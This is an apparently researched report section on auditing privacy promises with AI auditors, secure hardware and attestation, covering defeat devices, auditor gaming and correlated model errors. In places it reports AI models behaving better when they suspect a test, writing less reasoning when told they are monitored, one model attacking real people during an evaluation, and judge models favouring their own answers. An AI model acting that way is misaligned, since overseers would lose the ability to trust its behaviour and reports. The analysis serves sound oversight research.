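| Question | Answers with the right paper | Answers that changed with a wrong paper |
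|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 20 of 21 |
| Is there good evidence that the code produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 19 of 21 |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 of 21 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 of 21 |
| Does it implement cryptography correctly? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 of 21 |

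Five answers to the first two questions were unexpected because published code should match its paper, but Rowstron inspected them and judged them correct. The code for ALPS, a scheduling system, lacked the operating system changes its paper describes. FwdLLM's paper covers an Android version, but its code did not include one. StreamBox's code was an empty framework, which accounts for two of the five answers.

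The fifth answer was that the code for Sarathi-Serve, a system for running language models, could not have produced the paper's results. The experiment files were missing, but according to the paper, they are in a different version of the code. The answer may therefore have been correct for the files the auditor received but not for the project as a whole. A privacy auditor that received only part of a company's code could make the same mistake.

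When given the wrong papers, the system answered "no" all 42 times it was asked one of the first two questions. That is reassuring, but the test was easy because code for scheduling tasks looks nothing like a paper about video streaming. A program that breaks a privacy promise may differ by only a single line from one that keeps it. A harder test would be to make one small change to the paper or the code and check whether the auditor detects it.

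Answers to the other three questions were much less stable. Of the 63 answers, 18 (29%) changed, although the code was identical both times. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20%, which is true only if the total includes the first two questions. Rowstron regards all three questions as fairly subjective and says the answers that changed were mostly borderline. But answers to the cryptography question, the closest of the three to a privacy claim such as "we encrypt your data", were the least stable. Five of the eight changes there were switches between "yes" and "no".

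Rowstron used Google's coding tool Gemini CLI to check the auditor's verdicts instead of checking them all by hand. Gemini CLI used the same model as the auditor, with full access to the code, to answer the questions again and compare the two sets of answers. It disputed 11 of the auditor's answers, all to the last three questions. In four cases the auditor had reported faulty cryptography where Gemini CLI found only standard tools or no cryptography. In another, the auditor had called StreamBox complete, despite the empty files. Two runs of the same model are likely to share mistakes, so agreement on the other answers is weak evidence that they were right.

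The test also used software to simulate the TEE, because Rowstron's computer had no suitable one. The model ran on Google's servers, so although the regulator never saw the code, Google received any file contents the auditor needed to analyse. Only the program that called the model ran inside the simulated TEE, so a real attestation report would have covered that program but not the model that made the judgement.

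Rowstron's alternative is to run a smaller open model inside the TEE. This keeps the code private but may make the audit less accurate, since Llama 3.1 8B made far more mistakes than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Jin and Chen's tests. Larger models can now run in TEEs too. Allen and colleagues report that protecting a model on Nvidia's chips slows it by less than 7%. But using the strongest closed models would require their developers to offer them inside attested hardware, and an auditor's customers to accept a model whose workings they can't inspect.

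### Linking the audit to the running program

Agentic Witnessing fixes which files the auditor reads but does not verify that the program in use was built from them. Drizzle's owner could submit clean code for the audit and run a different program. Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (October 2026) proposes a way to link the audited source code to the finished program without publishing either.

The proposal runs two public programs, each in its own TEE. One compiles the company's source code, a step that Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues had proposed in 2025, and the other audits the same code. Each program produces a signed certificate, and a customer combines the two certificates with an ordinary attestation report from the company's server.

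| Evidence | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Build certificate | The source code's fingerprint and the fingerprint of the program compiled from it |
| Audit certificate | The source code's fingerprint, the audit instructions and the verdict |
| Report from the server | The fingerprint of the program now running |

The customer checks that both certificates contain the same source fingerprint and build settings, and that the compiled program's fingerprint matches the one from the server. If everything matches, the program on the server came from the source code that received the verdict. Drizzle's app could make these checks automatically and refuse to send a location if any failed. This would give users evidence about the server that they couldn't get by recording the phone's traffic.

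The company's own build doesn't have to be reproducible, because the TEE records its output. But customers need to know that the two public programs work as described, so those programs must be reproducible or available for anyone to inspect. This is much less work than making every company's build reproducible, since many companies could share the same two programs.

The audit instructions are also public, including the prompt if the auditor is a language model. Readers can therefore see whether the prompt asked the model to confirm compliance or to look for violations, a choice that strongly affected the verdicts in Shahriar and colleagues' tests. Imamura recommends that customers specify which audit they require, because a company could otherwise run many audits and show only the favourable ones.

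Each certificate applies to one version of the source code, so every update needs a new audit. Rowstron's audits took between 20 and 85 minutes, which would be practical for weekly releases. A company may also have to repeat an old audit, because Imamura's certificates become invalid if the manufacturer stops trusting the chip's software after finding a flaw. A language model might not give the same result the second time, as Rowstron's changing answers show, whereas a conventional scanner normally would.

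The chain can also omit libraries that the server's operating system supplies while a program runs. These libraries can change without affecting the program's fingerprint, so they need separate attestation.

Imamura has so far built only the audit step. The prototype ran on a real Intel SGX processor and produced a signed audit certificate for a Python program. The audit consisted of a syntax check and a scan by Bandit, a conventional tool that searches for known security problems. The prototype did not use a language model or include the build certificate or the customer's checks. An earlier project with a similar name, *Attestable Audits*, ran language models in TEEs, but it tested the models' own safety and did not audit code.

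### Which parts depend on the model

Suppose Imamura's full chain existed, and Drizzle's audit certificate contained the prompt "Find any code that shares location with third parties" and the verdict "None found". If the hardware worked, it would guarantee that a particular auditor program ran with that prompt on Drizzle's source code, that nobody changed the verdict afterwards, and that the server had loaded a program compiled from the same code.

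The verdict's accuracy would still depend on the model. If the model wrongly accepted 1% of leaking programs, roughly the rate for newer models on Farrag's exercises, about ten of every 1,000 companies with such programs would receive a certificate with a valid signature.

People also have to judge whether the prompt matches the policy and whether the model uses "third parties" in the same sense as the company's customers. Secure hardware helps here by fixing the prompt's exact wording and letting outsiders criticise it.

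Allen and colleagues describe a similar combination, in which a language model in a TEE audits private code and the attestation ties its verdict to the code's fingerprint. They present it as a solution to the secrecy problem. They also list the reliability of such audits as an open research question, particularly against code written to pass them.

A formal proof would reduce reliance on the AI model's judgment. In Imamura's design, a company submits a proof privately and a proof checker inside the TEE verifies it. Customers would learn that the code has the stated property without seeing the code or the proof, but they would still have to decide whether the formal statement of that property matched the policy.

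### Proving that nothing else runs

A third design from 2026, called an auditor in a box, starts with a written plan that lists the data each side will supply, all the code and prompts the TEE will run, and the outputs it will release. Both sides sign the plan, and the TEE runs nothing outside it. In the designers' example, a user supplies a batch of conversations with an AI system, and the AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The company receives totals but no text.

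Zero-data-retention contracts prevent an AI company from noticing misuse spread over many conversations. Under the proposed alternative, the company would store the conversations, encrypted so that only the program in the TEE can decrypt them. That program would answer only the questions in the signed plan.

A VPN company that adopted the scheme would have to change its promise from "we keep no logs" to "only this program can read our logs". The designers acknowledge that the second promise is weaker. Because the logs would exist, a flaw in the chip could expose them, and a court could order the company to preserve them, as happened to OpenAI.

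The design includes an appeals process for false accusations. Suppose the model flags Drizzle's code because of a function named "share_location" that only displays the location on the user's own screen. Drizzle could propose a second question, such as whether the function ever sends data over the network, and the model would answer it inside the TEE. Drizzle could also rename the function and have the model check again. A public record would list successful and failed appeals, so that a company couldn't quietly try one change after another until the accusation disappeared.

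The designers argue that appeals make it safe to use a more suspicious model, because the accused company has both the motive and the evidence to correct the model's mistakes. Appeals are a sensible way to reduce false rejections, but they don't reduce false acceptances, since a company that has wrongly passed an audit has no reason to appeal.

A demonstration runs on real secure hardware, but it is not ready for private data because any visitor can sign in as both parties and see what each has supplied. No hostile participant has yet seriously tried to defeat the system.

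The designers also note that, in all three designs, attestation can prove that an agreed process is running but can't rule out other processes. Drizzle's owner could run an attested server that deletes every location after use and a second, ordinary server that receives a copy. The policy's promise to delete locations would then be false even though the first server's certificates were accurate.

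An outsider could catch this by recording the app's traffic if the phone sent both copies. But if the company collected the second copy elsewhere, for example from a partner's app, neither the phone nor the TEE would reveal it. The designers propose bringing in a human auditor with wide access to the company's systems, who looks for other uses of the data and decides what the TEE should keep checking. The auditor has to return regularly to check that the attested process still handles the real data and to look for anything new running beside it.

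## Software and firms that adapt to the audit

A company can show its auditor something other than what customers get by running a second server beside the attested one. It can do the same with a single program that detects when someone is testing it.

Error rates measured on ordinary software are a poor guide to how an auditor will perform on a program written to pass the audit. Farrag found that newer models wrongly accept about 1% of buggy programs, but those bugs were accidental. A developer who expects the audit and can run the same auditor privately can keep revising a program until it passes. The auditor's average error rate then no longer matters, because the developer submits only a version that the auditor has already accepted.

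More testing can't expose software that detects the tests and behaves well during them. Suppose ten of every 100 weather apps leak their users' locations, and five of those ten stop leaking whenever they detect a test. Enough test sessions will expose the other five. Five of the 95 apps that pass (5.3%) still leak outside the tests, and more sessions of the same kind would not lower that figure.

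### Volkswagen's defeat devices

The standard example is Volkswagen's emissions software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. The law calls such software a "defeat device".

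American regulators certified cars in a laboratory, on rollers, using a published driving schedule. EPA said in its notice of violation that Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company later disclosed a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification. On the road, the cars with smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with larger engines up to nine times.

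Laboratory tests correctly measured how Volkswagen diesels behaved in the laboratory, but in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found high emissions in actual use. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, this work prompted the official investigation. When the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices.

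The Justice Department announced the criminal and civil penalties against Volkswagen and the indictment of six executives and employees in January 2017 (*Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, over what the department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* describes as a "decade-long scheme".

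Checking that each Volkswagen contained the certified software would have found nothing wrong, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. Some technical remedies proposed for AI systems share this limit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen as a precedent for the problem of auditing opaque AI systems. It proposes zero-knowledge proofs with which a company could show, for example, that it used an approved model, without revealing the model. Such a proof would stop a company from swapping in another model after approval, but it would not expose an approved model that behaves differently under test.

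### Apps and platforms that treat outsiders differently

Uber provided the clearest case in consumer software. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that the company had used a tool called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The app showed those officials cars that did not exist, while ordinary customers saw the real ones. Uber first defended the tool as protection against people who broke its terms of service, then said it would stop using it against local regulators.

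Two more recent cases, both at Meta, are less clear. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, describe a programme in which Meta shared data with outside scientists, who found inconsistencies in the data. In the other case, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of its effects on political polarisation, so the study's findings may not apply to the algorithm that people used at other times. A discrepancy like this doesn't prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone, since platforms change their algorithms for many reasons.

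### AI models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write a rule for recognising emissions tests. Software built on a language model can identify a task as a possible test without such a rule, because the model may detect signs that the task is artificial.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports findings from the institute and OpenAI that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

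In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for cases where the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, or whether they were better or worse.

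An auditor would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so almost as often as it does during audits, its behaviour under test would still be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. The suspicion can be mistaken. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as evidence of a real failure even when the model believed the situation was not real.

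This matters for policy audits because companies are adding AI agents to their products. Suppose Drizzle adds an assistant and promises that it never passes a user's messages to other companies. If a tester gives it an invented user with an invented diary, the assistant may behave better than it does with real users. Reading Drizzle's source code would not show whether this happens, because the difference would come from the model's training rather than from a line of code that detects tests.

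The auditor can be a target as well: text planted in audited material can sway an AI reader.

### What the auditor has to know

Researchers who study "manipulation-proof" auditing ask what an auditor can still conclude about a company that adapts to the audit. Most of their work is about discrimination, which they can measure simply as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

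*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a company that shows the auditor one model and later switches to another. The new model must give the same answers to the questions the auditor asked, since the auditor could ask them again, but its answers to other questions can change.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 possible applicants in each of two groups. An auditor asks about 100 from each group, and the lender approves 50 of each, so it appears to treat the groups equally. The lender can then approve all 900 remaining applicants in one group and reject all 900 in the other. Its overall approval rates would be 95% and 5%, without contradicting any answer it gave the auditor.

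Godinot and colleagues prove that if the company's model can fit any pattern of decisions, no method of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than picking them at random, because the auditor can't infer one answer from another. A less flexible model is easier to audit. If the lender could only set a minimum income, for instance, the auditor could infer many other decisions from each answer. Their experiments on common types of model confirmed that more flexible ones are easier to manipulate. They conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions from outside.

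An ordinary app is at least as flexible, because its developers can write a rule for any situation. Godinot and colleagues add that manipulation-proof auditing remains an open problem for measures of privacy.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a company that gives the auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers at the same time. Their auditor already knows the right answers for some cases, such as whether past applicants repaid their loans. A lender that alters its answers to look fair will get more of those cases wrong. If its error exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the answers are not genuine.

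Checking a company's answers against reference cases works only if the auditor keeps those cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can pass whenever an acceptable set of answers exists. The auditor accepts any set that is both fair and close enough to its expectations, so the company can work out such a set and submit it.

Secrecy doesn't guarantee success either. Let *δ* be the distance between the auditor's reference answers and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers. If *δ* is zero, the auditor cannot catch the company, because it expects fair answers. If *δ* is as large as *τ*, the auditor always catches the company. In between, the chance depends on the ratio of *δ* to *τ* and on the number of cases.

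The researchers tried this on two public datasets. In one, models predicted whether people in Minnesota had jobs, and in the other they predicted features of celebrities in photographs. A dishonest company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Raising the number of audit cases from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the hidden unfairness in only one of the four set-ups shown, predicting whether a celebrity was smiling. Good models seldom get that easy task wrong, so the auditor can set a strict threshold. These are worst-case results, because the company received all the audit cases together and knew they came from the auditor.

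A privacy auditor's secret knowledge could be a record of what the app does on ordinary people's phones. If Drizzle sends locations to an advertiser from volunteers' phones but never from the auditor's test phone, under the same settings and in the same country, the difference is a reason to suspect that the app recognizes the test. The West Virginia researchers had this kind of evidence about Volkswagen.

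The table compares three kinds of access with four ways a company's software could mislead an auditor.

| What the auditor faces | Attestation of the running program | Reading the source code | Recording traffic on users' devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different program from the one customers use | Catches it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| One program with a rule for recognising tests | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
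| An AI model that behaves better when it suspects a test | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it, if the model doesn't suspect a test there too |
| A hidden copy of the data made on the company's servers | Misses it | Misses it if the copying code is elsewhere | Misses it |

### Gaming an audit with honest software

A company can get a misleading result without deceptive code by choosing a narrow scope for the audit. If the company behind Drizzle sells users' locations from its server, it could commission an audit of whether the phone app contacts advertising networks directly, and truthfully announce that the app passed.

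Drizzle could also suspend its advertising contract for the week of the audit, or schedule the audit just before the contract begins. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, which gives a company time to prepare. A report that covers a single date, like KPMG's on ExpressVPN, does not protect against this kind of timing.

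Finally, a company can commission several audits and publish only the favourable ones, which Imamura calls selective disclosure.

Selective disclosure was expensive when every audit took a team of specialists a week or more, but AI audits are much cheaper. At the speed of Rowstron's tests, 50 audits would take 17 to 71 hours of running time.

Jin and Chen found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted 2.44% of programs that violated a claim in tests on short exercises. If an AI auditor has the same error rate and its runs are independent, the chance that a violating program passes at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0244)^*n*.

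| Independent runs | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 29 | 51% |
| 50 | 71% |
| 122 | 95% |

A violator who runs 50 audits therefore has a 71% chance of getting a certificate to publish, even though the auditor correctly identifies violators more than 97% of the time.

A published pass is much less reliable for customers when companies can run many audits and publish only the best result. If 5% of companies violate the claim and each company runs one audit, only about one in 600 of this model's passes is false. If 1,000 companies each run 50 audits and publish their best result, practically every honest company has a pass, but so do about 35 of the 50 violators, so one in 28 published passes is false.

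Real runs are not fully independent. Mahmud found that a model's repeated answers usually agree, so a violator who repeated an identical audit would gain much less than the table's figures imply. If every run gave the same answer, the chance of a pass would stay at 2.4%. It rises towards those figures when the runs use different models, instructions or versions of the code, and a company seeking a pass could vary all three.

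### Making audits harder to game

The simplest way to counter selective disclosure is to decide the audit's settings before it starts. Customers or a regulator would specify the claim, the auditor's model and instructions, the files the auditor must see and the number of runs. This would stop Drizzle from choosing the question after learning which answer it could get.

Someone also has to record every run, including the failures. Repetition then helps the customer. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate of 26.2%, an honest company would pass about 37 of 50 independent runs and a violator about one, so anyone who saw all 50 results could tell them apart. Imamura mentions an existing proposal for a public ledger that permanently stores signed statements about software. To use it for audits, the auditor would have to enter each run automatically when it begins, because a company that decided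 what to enter could leave out its failures. Signed transcripts, like those in Rowstron's design, would make it riskier to lie about what happened in a run.

A record of official runs doesn't include a company's private tests. The auditor program and its instructions are public in Imamura's design, so a company could run the program on its own machines until its code passed, and only then request an official audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' proof about public reference data points to the same weakness.

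One way to reconcile the two is to publish the method but choose the test accounts, regions and settings at random. The auditor would draw them only after the company had submitted a fingerprint of its code, and would publish the draw afterwards so that others could check it. The company could still rehearse, but it would have to prepare for every possible draw, and for many promises the easiest way to do that would be to keep them.

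Unannounced checks can catch a firm that behaves well only on the dates it expects to be audited. If Drizzle stops sharing locations only during one announced week a year, a check in a randomly chosen week has a 98% chance of falling in one of the other 51. EPA made a similar change a week after it accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reprints the agency's announcement that it was adding tests designed to look for such devices. According to the trade report *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), the agency would no longer rely exclusively on laboratory tests.

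The equivalent of a road test for an app is to measure what it sends from its users' own devices. These users have real accounts, habits and locations, so the app can't easily tell them apart from other users. As with test sessions, 299 volunteers would give a 95% chance of catching a leak that affects a random 1% of users. But whoever recorded the volunteers' traffic would be collecting the data the audit is meant to protect. The recordings should therefore stay on each volunteer's phone, where software would report only which kinds of data went to which companies.

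Servers are harder to check without warning because the auditor needs the company's permission to access them. A no-logs provider could grant that permission in advance, by contract, and let the auditor pick the day and the machines. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want continuous audits because a platform can change its model in harmful ways as soon as a one-time audit ends. Whether a company would accept such terms depends partly on who hires the auditor.

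## Who chooses, pays and builds the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can avoid one that insists on unannounced visits and drop one whose verdicts it dislikes. An auditor can depend on the company in at least four ways, and money is only one of them. The table shows how each changes when a language model takes over a human auditor's work.

| Kind of independence | What the auditor needs | Effect of using an AI auditor |
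|---|---|---|
| Financial | An income that doesn't depend on the verdict | The model earns nothing, but the firm selling the audit does. Lower costs make it easier for a regulator or charity to pay instead. |
| Control over scope and publication | The power to choose the question and publish the answer | The company can choose the model and the prompt, unless someone else fixes them first. |
| Access to evidence | Evidence that the company didn't select | A model in secure hardware can read code that the company wouldn't show a person, but the company may still choose the files. |
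| Independence of error | Mistakes that differ from other checkers' mistakes | Copies of one model mostly repeat each other's mistakes, and different models share many. |

An AI auditor can improve access but will probably make shared errors worse. Its effect on money and control depends on who sets up the audit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required potentially heavy polluters to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they hire and pay. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

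Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

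- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

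Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

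Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The difference in reporting remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so it did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat visits. Higher pay without checking would still allow bribes. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

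A regulator could try the same design on apps, but a software audit is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. The engineers could measure the same chimney with the same instruments, usually ten days after the auditor did. A second auditor of Drizzle would need the same version of the app and the same access to its servers. If the same language model did both audits, any mistakes it made both times would make the first audit look more accurate than it was.

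### Privacy seals and automated compliance

Websites have paid certification firms for privacy seals since the late 1990s. A seal is a badge indicating that the firm has approved the site's privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman checked sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known of these firms, against the results of SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. In data from 2006, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of other sites.

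Edelman argued that a badge is worth most to sites that visitors have reason to distrust, and that loose checks let those sites buy one. The study is evidence only about the seal's general value, because SiteAdvisor did not test whether sites kept their privacy promises.

TRUSTe's website claimed that the firm recertified its clients every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

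A similar dispute over automated audits began in March 2026. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells AI agents that collect evidence and write reports for companies seeking certification under security standards such as SOC 2. According to Inc., Delve promised to finish the process in days instead of the usual weeks or months, and one of its founders claimed more than 1,000 customers. An outside audit firm is still supposed to review the evidence and reach its own conclusion.

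*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the company Delve of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for firms that simply approved them. DeepDelver, which Corporate Compliance Insights describes as a group of anonymous former customers, alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, including the same grammatical errors, and that draft reports already contained conclusions.

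According to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*, Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading. The article also describes a Delve employee later giving DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos. Reports under the same standard naturally share a lot of wording, so similar wording alone proves little, but conclusions written before any testing would be far more serious.

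If the allegations are true, the firms signing the reports were not checking them, so better AI agents would not have solved the problem. Some of the weaker models in Doria and colleagues' tests wrote professional reports on audits that never took place, so a detailed report no longer shows that anyone did the work. Legal liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

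### When the company picks the model

A company that commissions an AI audit may be able to choose the model, the prompt and the files. In Jin and Chen's yes-or-no test on HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B approved buggy programs seven times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If the models differed as much when checking privacy claims, a company with something to hide could choose Llama and still truthfully advertise an AI audit.

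A human auditor who thinks the audit question is too narrow can object or resign. A model can flag the problem too, but the company can delete the warning and rerun the audit with different instructions.

The developer of the auditor's model may also have a stake in the verdict. Suppose Drizzle's assistant runs on a model from the same developer. If the auditor found that the assistant was leaking messages, the developer could lose customers. The developer could train the auditor to be lenient towards its own products, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

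Models may be lenient in this way without anyone intending it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than a panel of other models did. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced this preference by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. Earlier research, summarised in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), found that models can also favour related models from the same developer.

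Part of this preference may arise because a model that gets a hard question wrong can't see the mistake in its own answer. It might approve the same mistake from anyone else. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how strongly a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how strongly it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

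A more capable model would make fewer innocent mistakes, but if a model really prefers its own work, the remedy is an auditor from a different developer. Either way, letting the model that wrote Drizzle's code audit it is risky, because it may miss a leak it also missed while writing. The size of this effect in a privacy audit is unknown, since ranking medical answers is a very different task.

### Auditors that miss the same violations

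Using several auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. Three auditors that each miss 10% of violations will all miss the same violation only 0.1% of the time (0.1³) if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they have identical blind spots.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, for instance that a leaking app conforms. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they both accept a share of

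*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The table applies the formula to two auditors that each miss 10% of violations. The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

| Correlation between the auditors' errors | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 (models from different families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (models from the same family) | 4.2% |
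| 1 (identical blind spots) | 10% |

The measurements come from 15 open models that judged statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". For these averages, the researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The models' written answers had a similar average correlation of 0.25.

In the actual tests, mixing families helped less than one would expect from the table. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. Anyone choosing a second AI auditor should therefore consider its accuracy before who made it.

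Other studies have found stronger overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting errors overstate the overlap somewhat, because a surprising event makes almost everyone wrong in the same direction.

Legal questions have clearer right answers, but models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

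An audit could use this by having a person investigate any violation that even one model reports, instead of taking a vote. This would produce more false alarms. If 15 models each independently flagged 5% of the apps that follow their policies, 54% of those apps would be flagged at least once (1 − 0.95^15).

As AI models improve, their errors may not become more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

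Testers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. A tester can ask two models whether Drizzle shares location with advertisers and, separately, whether it withholds location from them. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It missed the rest because both models had accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

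A second check that uses different evidence is probably more useful than another model reading the same files. A recording of Drizzle's traffic can reveal a leak that every model missed in the code, because the recording doesn't depend on anyone understanding the code.

### The case for paid auditors

An auditor with no ties to a company has no reason to please it. But Bogen points out in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that such auditors often lack the technical details they need and may be unable to tell whether the data they receive are accurate.

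Auditors can inspect much more when the company hires them. KPMG and Securitum could inspect VPN companies' internal systems because those companies had hired them. The fee also pays for expertise and time, and a confidentiality agreement makes it safer for the company to reveal its code.

Gujarat's auditors filed many false reports even though they were paid experts with access to the factories. The experiment made auditors more honest by no longer letting factories choose them or control their fees, and by having someone else check their work. Auditors under the new system kept their access and earned nearly twice the usual fee.

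This arrangement would be hard to copy for no-logs audits. Gujarat's factories faced closure if they failed to submit an audit, whereas a VPN company usually commissions one voluntarily and could refuse an auditor it hadn't chosen. A law could change that, and so could an app store that made random assignment of auditors a condition of listing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining deep access with stronger safeguards at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body could withdraw auditors' accreditation for poor work. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more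 demand for audits, though the paper calls for alternatives to having the audited company pay.

Their proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point |
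| AAL-2 | Uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assurances for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

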